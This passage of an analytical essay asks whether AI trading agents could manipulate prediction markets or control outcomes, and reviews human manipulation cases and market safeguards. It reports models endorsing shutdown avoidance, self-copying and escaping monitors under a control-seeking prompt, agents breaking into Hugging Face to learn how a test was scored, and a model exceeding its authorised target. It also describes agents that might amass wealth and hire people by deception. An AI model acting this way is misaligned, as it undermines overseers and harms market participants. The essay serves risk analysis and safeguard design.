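*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how far a short addition to the prompt could raise or lower the kind of behaviour Omohundro predicted. The study used 76 scenarios designed to tempt a model into acts such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or escaping monitoring. Each prompt ended with one of two short passages. One prioritised finishing the task without interruption and encouraged the model to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required the model to be open and accept being overruled, and forbade deception, resisting shutdown, copying itself and similar acts. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed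 the behaviour.

The models were versions of Qwen3, which anyone can download and modify. "Base" versions have not been trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" versions reason longer before answering. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge marked as showing the behaviour.

| Qwen3 version | Told to finish and keep control | Told to accept oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 66% | 24% |
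| 4B Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4B Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30B Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30B Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73% | 4% |

The largest effect was in the 30B Instruct version, where the rate fell from 81.69% (58 of 71 responses) to 2.82% (2 of 71). A difference of a point or two between models is a single response and could be chance, but the gap between the two passages is far too large for that.

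This is somewhat encouraging for anyone deploying a market agent. A line about oversight is easy to add, and among the models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones obeyed it at least as well as the smaller ones. But the restraining passage named many of the behaviours that the scenarios tested. A trading firm would have to name the forms of manipulation it wanted to prevent, and its agent might find one that nobody had listed. A client could also add a line with the opposite aim just as easily. Hoscilowicz makes this point about models that anyone can download, arguing that whatever lets a builder restrain such a model also helps someone who wants it to misbehave.

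The study doesn't include prompts with neither passage, so it can't show what the models would do with a plain task. It also scored only single written answers, and a model that endorses escaping its monitors in one answer might not succeed, or even try, over a year of trading. Hoscilowicz warns against inferring intent from outputs that a judge has labelled as deception. The same caution applies to Fable 5's reasoning about cartels, although customers who pay more for a drink are worse off whether or not the model intended it.

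### Finding out how the score works

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

The program that scores a test acts like a settlement source because it decides what counts as success. An agent that learns how the program works can aim at whatever it measures, even where that differs from the task. This is like a trader breaking into a weather office to learn exactly how the staff read the snow gauge, which is a step short of tampering with the gauge. The agents also had no bets and no opponents to take money from, so the incident is better evidence of how far agents will go to learn what earns a reward than of what they would do to win a bet.

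OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it attacks anything beyond its authorised target. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is OpenAI's test of its own models, and it measures whether a model stays within its permissions. A trading agent can manipulate a market without exceeding its permissions. For example, it can push Bitcoin's price past the threshold of a five-minute contract in the last seconds, using orders its owner has authorised it to place.

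## How far traders have controlled real outcomes, and what stops them

People have tried to manipulate betting and financial markets for well over a century, for money and for politics. Their attempts show when interference succeeds or fails. An AI agent trading on the same exchanges would face the same prices, payouts and costs, though these attempts don't show what it would do.

### Moving a price without changing the event

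At 2:30 pm on October 15, 2004, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election was trading at 54 on the online exchange TradeSports, where a price of 100 meant certainty. Within minutes it fell to 10. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades caused the fall, and a commentator accused the seller of trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry.

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, measured how long the effects of such attacks lasted in three election markets.

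| Market | Attack | How long the effect lasted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, September 13, 2004 | Heavy selling took 13 points off Bush's price in 14 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| TradeSports, October 15, 2004 | One investor took 44 points off it in about three minutes | About three minutes |
| New York election betting, 1880–1944 | Party operatives allegedly bet to make their candidates look stronger | Days |
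| Iowa Electronic Market, 2000 | The researchers made random investments equal to about 2% of trading | A few hours |

The Iowa exchange ran two markets that depended on the candidates' shares of the vote. When Rhode and Strumpf tried to manipulate prices in only one, prices in the other hardly moved, so traders evidently didn't mistake the manipulated price for news.

An attack like this can't meet the break-even condition for outcome control unless the false price itself changes votes. If the October seller had bought back immediately, they would have lost over 10% of an investment of about $20,000. But the attack received wide press coverage, so a seller who wanted publicity for Kerry got it for much less than the $200,000 that a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* would have cost.

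Early laboratory evidence supported the same conclusion. In an experiment that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders had a reason to push the price in one direction. According to Dai and colleagues' summary, the other traders expected this and discounted the biased orders, so prices stayed accurate. Hanson and Oprea later argued on theoretical grounds that a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because trades made at bad prices give well-informed traders more to gain and so more reason to take part.

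*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports an experiment in which well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted prices in 817 real markets and could still detect the effects 60 days later, although they had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders and more trading were harder to distort.

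These results are consistent if correcting a manipulated price takes informed traders with enough money and time to bet against the manipulator. A presidential election market has plenty of such traders, but a small market may have none. Manipulation can also do damage without moving a price. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of accurate prices and chose worse policies.

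### Moving the price that decides a bet

Other traders may correct a false price within a few minutes, but that can be too slow if a contract settles on the price at a single moment, as Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract originally did.

Dai and colleagues compared Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched on February 12, 2026. They measured the imbalance between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. Relative to the rest of the period, this imbalance was 50% larger after the launch than in the summer of 2025, before Polymarket had any contracts of this kind. After the launch, about a tenth of the price movement in those seconds reversed within the next ten seconds, which hadn't happened before. Trades based on news should move a price permanently, so the reversal suggests that many of the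 late orders weren't based on news.

The effect was strongest where a push could most easily change the result. In about 6% of rounds, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In these rounds, the late jump in the imbalance was almost four times as large as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

The researchers then classed a round as manipulated if its final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical imbalance earlier in the same round. A tenth of all rounds, 1,613, met this threshold. In August 2026, Polymarket switched to settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, which let the researchers repeat the test. The table shows how often the underdog, the side priced as less likely, won in normal rounds and in rounds where a big late push went against the favourite.

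| Favourite's price before the end | Single price: normal | Single price: pushed | Average price: normal | Average price: pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50–0.60 | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| $0.60–0.70 | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| $0.70–0.80 | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| $0.80–0.90 | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| $0.90–1.00 | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

When the contract settled on a single price, a late push overturned a nearly certain result about one time in three. This alone doesn't prove manipulation, because real news in the last seconds would also bring heavy orders and reverse the expected result. But the extra late trading in closely balanced rounds disappeared after the exchange changed the settlement rule. This is better evidence of manipulation, because the rule change wouldn't have stopped news from arriving.

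Dealers who had sold contracts might also have bought Bitcoin to hedge. But late pushes overturned some rounds in which one side had been more than 90% certain to win. At that level of certainty, small movements in Bitcoin barely change the contract's value, so a dealer has almost nothing to hedge.

The estimate of who profited is weaker. Dai and colleagues counted a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated rounds and made at least $2,000 across those rounds. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 243,000 wallets would pass this test by luck. Lucky wallets would also tend to break even in the other rounds, as the suspected manipulators did. Choosing the wallets from half of the manipulated rounds and measuring their profits in the other half would help separate luck from a real advantage. The Binance records also don't identify traders, so the researchers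 can't tell from them whether the owners of these wallets placed the late orders.

The study's profit figures cover only Polymarket and exclude its fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin. Applying the break-even condition requires an estimate of that trading cost. In a typical manipulated round, the threshold implies a push of at least $290,000. Suppose that buying and reselling that much Bitcoin costs 0.2%, or $580. If the push raises the underdog's chance from 41% to 65%, a trader needs just over 2,400 contracts to break even. That position was realistic, since about 105,000 contracts changed hands in the median round.

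Moving a price with larger orders leaves less profit. In their test of the hedging explanation, Dai and colleagues report about $1.7 million of Bitcoin orders in the final ten seconds. The suspected wallets together earned $5,096 per manipulated round. If the average push was as large as $1.7 million, trading costs of 0.3% would have wiped out those earnings. The manipulation was probably profitable, since it continued for months, but the profit may have been well below the $8.2 million the wallets made on Polymarket.

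A manipulator also has a reason not to push the price in every round. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers can't tell a push from an order based on information. The more often they expect a push, the less they raise their prices after a late purchase, so each push achieves less. Someone who buys the "up" contract without trying to manipulate the price is also slightly less likely to be paid, because dealers respond less to all late purchases of Bitcoin, including those by informed traders.

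### Threats and violence

Other bettors have tried to change a result by pressuring people. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026), Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, describes what followed his short report on March 10, 2026, that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, hurting nobody. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the contract's rules, an intercepted missile didn't count.

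People who had bet on "no" wanted Fabian to write that the explosion came from the debris of an intercepted missile. They began with polite emails and then circulated a forged reply in which he agreed to the correction. A man calling himself Haim sent him deadlines and details about his family, and wrote that the bettors stood to lose $900,000 and would spend at least that much to "finish" him. He also offered Fabian money. Another bettor offered a different journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report.

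Fabian was frightened enough to consider changing the report, according to an interview reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but he left it as it was and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

These bettors were trying to control the source used to settle the bet, since the missile had already landed. If they had $900,000 at stake, even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a "no" result was worth $9,000 to them. Sending a threatening message costs almost nothing, so the main downside for them was the risk of punishment.

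It is less clear how much a changed article would have helped the traders. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA can vote on disputed results. Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* describes a contract that had resolved to "yes" twice and was waiting for a final decision. A changed article might have swayed the voters, but they could also have relied on the video of the explosion and the army's statements.

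In 2017, a man named in court as Sergej W. bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund in an attempt to cause the outcome he had bet on. He had borrowed money to buy options that would gain value if the club's shares fell, and prosecutors said he hoped to bring the price down by killing players. His three bombs injured a player and a police officer. He left letters that blamed Islamists, but unusual options trades helped investigators find him, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison for attempted murder.

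An option's value depends on how far the share price falls, so the gain from controlling the outcome is the number of options multiplied by the change in the value of each. One person could afford the materials and the options, but the likely prison sentence made the plan irrational even for someone indifferent to the victims.

An AI agent can't go to prison. If developers reward it only for profit, imprisoning its owner won't deter it either, unless that also stops the agent from trading. The restraints that work on human traders may therefore work on such an agent only if they take away its money or its ability to trade.

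### Making contracts harder to rig

An exchange can limit how much a manipulator can change the probability of an outcome, make that change more expensive, or cap the number of contracts she holds. Polymarket's new settlement rule made each push on the price less effective. An order that lifts Bitcoin's price for the last ten seconds raises a 60-second average by only a sixth of that amount. To get the same effect, a manipulator would have to make a push about six times as large or keep the price up for the whole minute. In the earlier example, the larger push would cost about $3,500, and she would need about 14,500 contracts to break even.

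After the switch to a 60-second average, traders could have adapted by spreading their orders over the minute, but Dai and colleagues found little sign of this. They also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated rounds during the 79 days before the switch. In the 79 days after it, the same wallets made $8,000 in such rounds. Part of that drop could be due to chance, because the researchers had chosen the wallets for their earlier profits. The disappearance of the late trading is firmer evidence that the switch worked.

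Longer rounds also limit manipulation. In the researchers' model, each ordinary order is a purchase or a sale, and a final push can change the result only if purchases and sales are almost equal in number. That happens less often the longer trading continues. Suppose informed traders place a fifth of the orders and everyone else trades at random. The chance that purchases and sales are exactly equal is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and about 4% after fifty. A manipulator can still buy contracts in a long round, but a final push is rarely worthwhile.

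Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract supports this. Before the five-minute contract existed, the fifteen-minute one raised the late imbalance on Binance by only about 7%, and Dai and colleagues found no reversal afterwards. The fifteen-minute contract was popular at the time, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain the difference.

Using several settlement sources prevents manipulation only if no one can move them all together. Polymarket settled its Bitcoin contracts on a price that a service called Chainlink combined from many exchanges, but this didn't prevent manipulation. When a large order moved Bitcoin's price on Binance, other traders bought where it was cheaper and sold where it was more expensive, which moved prices on the other exchanges to match within seconds.

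Physical measurements can be more independent. If a snowfall contract settled on the middle reading of three gauges in different parts of a city, someone who poured snow into one could move the result only between the other two readings. Controlling the result completely would require tampering with two gauges unnoticed. Requiring two separate news reports could protect journalists in the same way, as long as the second reporter had not copied the first.

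Position limits can make it unprofitable to push an outcome by capping how many contracts a trader holds. If a push costs $580 and raises the underdog's chance by 24 percentage points, a trader limited to 1,500 contracts gains only $360 from it on average. But if she held another 1,500 contracts in a second wallet, she would gain $720, more than the push costs. Polymarket's public records don't show who owns each wallet, so enforcing a limit requires identity checks. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the combined holdings of all the copies that one firm runs. Even then, it wouldn't cover what a trader gains from the outcome outside the market.

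Dai and colleagues also suggest taxing Bitcoin trades made just before settlement, or settling at a random time. A tax would make moving the price more expensive, and a random settlement time would force a manipulator to keep the price distorted for longer. Both measures would also affect people with honest reasons to trade just before settlement.

### Detecting interference and proving intent

Surveillance has to distinguish people who changed a result from those who knew it in advance. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports a firm's finding that a group of accounts won 98% of their bets on the Iran war. Israeli prosecutors had already charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet on the war of June 2025, as Fabian also mentions.

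If these suspicions are correct, the bettors used inside knowledge rather than control over events, so their profits aren't evidence that people arrange wars to win bets. The distinction is hardest to apply to someone with authority over the event. A general who bets on an attack he is about to order has inside information, but the bet could also give him a reason to go ahead. His trading record would look the same whether or not the bet influenced his decision.

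Monitoring works best when someone can link a bet to the action that decided it. Polymarket's public ledger let Dai and colleagues trace bets on the Bitcoin contract, but Binance would have to identify the people behind the late orders. In the Dortmund case, police could link the options to a suspect because his broker knew who he was. An exchange that sees only its own trades may miss interference elsewhere.

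Once investigators have identified a trader, they often have to prove what she intended. The US ban on spoofing applies only if the trader meant to cancel the order when she placed it. To win a traditional price-manipulation case, the authorities must show that the trader specifically intended to create an artificial price. Requiring proof of intent protects honest traders, because large orders move prices and people cancel orders for ordinary reasons.

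A legal requirement to prove intent is hard to apply when nobody at a firm wanted its system to manipulate anything. A firm could tell an agent to maximise profit, and the agent could learn by trial and error that false orders are profitable, as the learner in Byrd's simulation did. The program's internal numbers don't amount to an intent that a court would recognise, and the owner may not know what it has learned. If the agent is a language model, investigators may find a plan in its written notes, but they would still have to show that the plan is evidence of what the owner intended.

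Some rules don't require proof of intent. A broader US rule against fraud and manipulation also covers reckless conduct, so a firm that ignored clear warnings about its agent could be liable. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that are likely to give a false impression of supply, demand or price, whether or not the trader meant to mislead anyone. US law also requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", regardless of any trader's state of mind.

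Rules based on effects or on a firm's precautions suit autonomous agents better than rules based on intent. They could require a firm to test an agent before letting it trade, keep records of its decisions and stop it when its orders repeatedly move a settlement price the agent has bet on. Regulators would still have to decide how much movement to tolerate, because an honest fund, perhaps unaware of the contract, can move the price as much as a manipulator by buying $1 million of Bitcoin ten seconds before the contract settles.

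## Whether trading skill would turn into wealth and power

The wallets that Dai and colleagues suspect of manipulating Bitcoin contracts made about $10,000 each in two months, which wouldn't buy much influence. To endanger the public, an agent would have to become far richer and then turn its money into power. A small advantage in forecasting can multiply an agent's money very quickly, but only while its bets are small compared with the market.

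### How an edge compounds

Suppose an agent can find contracts that cost $0.50 and have a 55% chance of paying $1. If it bet all its money each time, it would soon lose everything, and if it always bet $10, most of its growing wealth would sit idle. The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of wealth to bet for the fastest long-run growth. At even odds, with a probability *p* of winning, the share is:

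2*p* − 1

The agent should therefore bet 10% of its money. With $1,000, it buys 200 contracts for $100 and ends up with either $1,100 or $900. Its average growth per bet, measured by the logarithm of its wealth, is:

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

At 0.5% growth per bet, 1,000 independent bets would typically multiply the agent's money about 150 times. Luck would still matter a lot. The multiple would be between 6 and 3,500 about two-thirds of the time, and the agent would have a 6% chance of finishing with less money than it started with.

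Growth depends heavily on the agent's edge, the gap between the true probability and the price. If contracts priced at 50% had a true chance of 51%, an agent following the Kelly rule would stake only 2% of its money on each bet, and 1,000 bets would typically add just 22%. Overconfidence also reduces growth. An agent that believes these contracts have a 55% chance of paying, when the true chance is 52.5%, bets twice as much as it should. Its money typically doesn't grow, even though it wins more often than it loses.

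The bets also have to be independent, and a thousand contracts on the same election are closer to a single bet. An agent that makes one independent bet a day would need almost three years to make 1,000.

If the agent with the 55% contracts made 3,000 bets, its $1,000 would typically become more than $3 billion. Its next bet would put over $300 million on one contract, while all trading on Kalshi and Polymarket totaled about $24 billion in April 2026. The agent would run out of people willing to sell at $0.50 long before that.

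### Why large trades earn less

In share markets, the price impact of a large order roughly follows a square-root rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price movement. Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, investors trade $1 billion of it each day, and an agent knows that the share is 0.5% too cheap. By the time the agent has bought 6.25% of the day's volume, or $62.5 million, its own buying has pushed the price up by 0.5%, since 0.02 × √0.0625 = 0.005. Buying more would not be profitable. The agent paid less for its earlier shares, so it makes about $104,000. An agent with $10 billion couldn't make more from the same discovery.

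A better forecast is worth much more than extra capital. If the share were 1% too cheap, the agent could buy four times as much at twice the average profit per share, and make eight times as much money. By the same arithmetic, its profit falls by seven-eighths if other traders close half the price gap before it acts.

Rivals with similar models notice the same mistakes in prices, so they are likely to compete for the same trades. Ten agents that find the same underpriced share can together buy only about $62.5 million of it before the price is right, so they split roughly the profit that one of them could have made alone.

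The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, shows that a trader can keep an edge over rivals for decades, but that even an exceptional edge works only on a limited amount of money. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund's trading returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At a steady 66%, $1 million would have grown to almost $7 trillion. Medallion actually made about $100 billion, because Renaissance held the fund to around $10 billion in its later years and paid out the profits.

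### Whether accurate traders end up with the money

The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that, under certain conditions, traders whose predictions remain less accurate than others' eventually hold almost none of the wealth. Lawrence Blume and David Easley generalised the result in 2006 and showed when it fails.

A simple case shows how it works. Traders A and B each divide their money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to their beliefs. After each event, A's wealth relative to B's changes by this factor:

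A's probability for what happened / B's probability for what happened

Suppose the true chance is always 55%. A knows this, while B, who stands for everyone else, always believes it is 50%. If A starts with a thousandth of the money, it will typically hold about 13% after 1,000 events and 96% after 2,000. The price is an average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it moves from 50% towards 55% as A grows richer. A's growth slows as the price becomes more accurate and B has less to lose, but A still ends up with nearly all the money.

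Real markets don't meet all the conditions behind this result. It assumes that traders can bet on every uncertainty that affects their wealth, and Blume and Easley show that less accurate traders can survive in markets where this isn't possible. It also assumes that losing traders bring in no new money, but real bettors get paid every month. Spending matters too. If A spent 0.6% more of its wealth than B between events, A would lose ground despite its better forecasts. An AI agent that spends very little could therefore overtake people who forecast slightly better but live off their winnings.

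In the theory, accurate beliefs have an advantage, but more than one agent can hold them. If fifty agents forecast equally well, they can all survive, and none has a forecasting edge it could use to take the others' money.

The simple case also leaves out traders who deliberately use their size to influence prices. Neuhann and Sockin (2023), in *Wealth Dynamics and Financial Market Power*, model large investors who do this. A large investor who is selling holds back part of what she would like to sell, which keeps the price up. She stops when:

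price − value of the contract to her = price impact of one more contract × number sold

If each extra contract sold lowers the price by a hundredth of a cent, a trader who has sold 1,000 contracts stops selling while the price is still 10 cents above what the contract is worth to her. A small investor who has sold ten stops when the difference is a tenth of a cent.

An investor who holds back from selling gets a higher price but keeps risks that she would otherwise have sold. The richest investors trade the most and so hold back the most, which makes their fortunes depend on a few assets. Some of them then lose heavily. Poorer rivals can also profit from the richest investors' greater need to trade. Neuhann and Sockin therefore expect "churn at the top of the wealth distribution", with no permanent winner. However, all the investors in their model have the same beliefs, so it doesn't cover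 the case where the largest trader is also the best forecaster.

### How well AI systems forecast

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, entrants forecast things like whether an EU country will restrict the building of data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If good forecasting is this cheap, many traders can have it, and any one trader's large edge is unlikely to last.

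One Cup has only about fifty questions, which is a small sample, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part in such contests. Only two people and two AI systems from the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

Metaculus, the forecasting website that holds the Cup, runs a better test, in which a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, the professionals beat the bots by an average of 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. That lead could easily have been luck, since Metaculus's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

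*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
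| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer test, four of the ten professionals still beat every one of the 274 individual bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But the superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, argues that nobody can declare a winner until both sides answer the same questions at the same time. His company, Good Judgment, sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus test meets that standard, although Hatch doesn't count its professionals as superforecasters.

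These results suggest that the best AI systems forecast events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. An agent with a ten-year plan would need to forecast much further ahead than the Cup tests. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, adds that AI systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Under the Kelly rule, overconfidence alone could stop a trader's money from growing.

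How much further forecasting could improve is uncertain. For events that will happen but that a prediction market prices at 50%, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that the best possible AI would give an average probability of 54% to 62%. It calls some of the arithmetic behind this "napkin math".

An average improvement of four points can hide a much larger trading edge. Suppose an AI forecasts 64% for half the markets priced at 50% and 36% for the other half, and the events happen at those rates. Its average forecast for the events that do happen is 54%, yet each forecast differs from the market price by 14 points. If it sized its bets by the Kelly rule, its money would grow by about 4% a bet and double roughly every 17 bets. Limited market size and equally good rivals would probably stop this growth well before the limits of prediction did.

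### What AI traders have earned

In the best-known result, Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. His money doubled about every two weeks, and another seven months at that rate would have given him more than $100 billion. When Astral Codex Ten asked him whether he could do it again, he said that his AI had already taken the easy money and that people with similar AIs were now competing with him.

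His main advantage may have been speed. A person can spend hours finding one mispriced contract, then bet only a few thousand dollars on it before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, so its gains can compound over many separate bets. But his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, which makes it poor evidence of what AI traders usually earn. FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth in the Cup, had a more ordinary result. Its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% between June and September.

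In a larger live contest, 56 AI agents bet on Polymarket throughout the 39-day 2026 football World Cup. Stair AI (2026), which ran the contest and sells software for recording how agents reason, reports that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. The company also found that in 24% of bets, agents went against the outcome that their reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible, because an agent that gives a team a 40% chance should still buy a contract on it at $0.30.

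Stair AI's announcement doesn't give the agents' total profits, and 103 matches would be too few to judge their skill anyway. It takes about 600 independent even-odds bets to tell a trader who wins 55% of the time from one who wins half the time, with a 20% chance of missing real skill and a 5% chance of seeing skill where there is none. Having 56 agents doesn't solve the problem, because they all bet on the same matches.

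Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and he expects AI systems to dominate the prediction markets soon. Amateurs would then lose money faster, but with more AI systems competing, each would find fewer mistakes to exploit.

### From money to power

A rich agent could buy computing power and run more copies of itself. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of agents that someone can deploy as a source of power, separate from how good each agent is. It warns that well-funded groups could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations or mass-produce personalised propaganda. A rich agent could also pay for lawyers, lobbyists, advertising and voting shares.

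Trading profits have bought political influence before. Robert Mercer and James Simons both made fortunes at Renaissance, and each gave millions of dollars to support candidates in the 2016 US elections. Mercer backed Republicans and Simons backed Democrats, so their donations partly offset each other.

Both men could own property, sign contracts and meet politicians. Courts don't currently recognise AI systems as owners, so a trading agent's profits belong to the person or firm that runs it. The agent can spend them only if someone gives it access or it gets access by deception. Cryptocurrency makes spending easier, because anyone who holds the secret key to a wallet can move the money in it. But the agent would still need a person or company to buy a building or a stake in an exchange on its behalf. Large purchases also attract attention. In the United States, for example, investors must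 disclose owning more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares.

Sharp and colleagues describe banks, cloud providers and large software platforms as gatekeepers that can control what an agent can do. A bank can freeze an account, and a cloud provider can switch off the computers the agent runs on. Gatekeepers are a weaker safeguard if they don't know who their customer is, or if they earn so much from a rich customer that they don't want to lose the business. An agent could also hire people online who never learn that their employer is a machine.

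Sharp and colleagues are concerned with people and firms that use agents, rather than with agents that control their own wealth. A successful trading agent would most likely make its owner more powerful first. That could also harm the public, even if the agent neither wanted power nor escaped anyone's control.

### When an agent outgrows its market

An agent could stop growing once it reaches the limit on profitable trades. Renaissance paid money out when it reached that limit, and a forecasting company can sell its predictions to others. But an agent that maximises its own wealth might then find controlling outcomes more attractive.

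While an agent's money is growing quickly through trading, it has little financial reason to spend much on influence. Suppose a scheme to control an outcome costs $1 million and returns $1.5 million a month later. An agent that can double its money in a month by forecasting would make $500,000 more by betting the $1 million instead. Once the agent has more money than it can usefully bet, the $1 million would otherwise sit idle, so the scheme would add $500,000 to its wealth.

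An agent that controls outcomes can also create a larger gap between price and value than it could find by research. In the share example, the agent earned about $104,000 by spotting a 0.5% error in the price. If it could secretly cause an event that raised the share's value by 1%, it would earn about $833,000 under the square-root rule, less the cost of causing the event.

Market size limits this strategy too. If an agent can buy only 10,000 contracts that pay $1 each, even complete control of the outcome can't earn it more than $10,000. Small markets in events that one person can decide are the easiest to rig, but they offer little to an agent that already has billions. The markets large enough to matter to it are mostly about things like interest rates and national elections, which are much harder to control and which many powerful people watch.

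The agent would also have to predict what would happen if it acted, which is harder than predicting what will happen anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts the blog consulted thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

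An owner can weaken an agent's incentive to control outcomes by regularly withdrawing profits, as Renaissance did, and by scoring the agent on the money it pays out. The agent then has less reason to accumulate a fortune, although it would still gain from rigging an individual bet.
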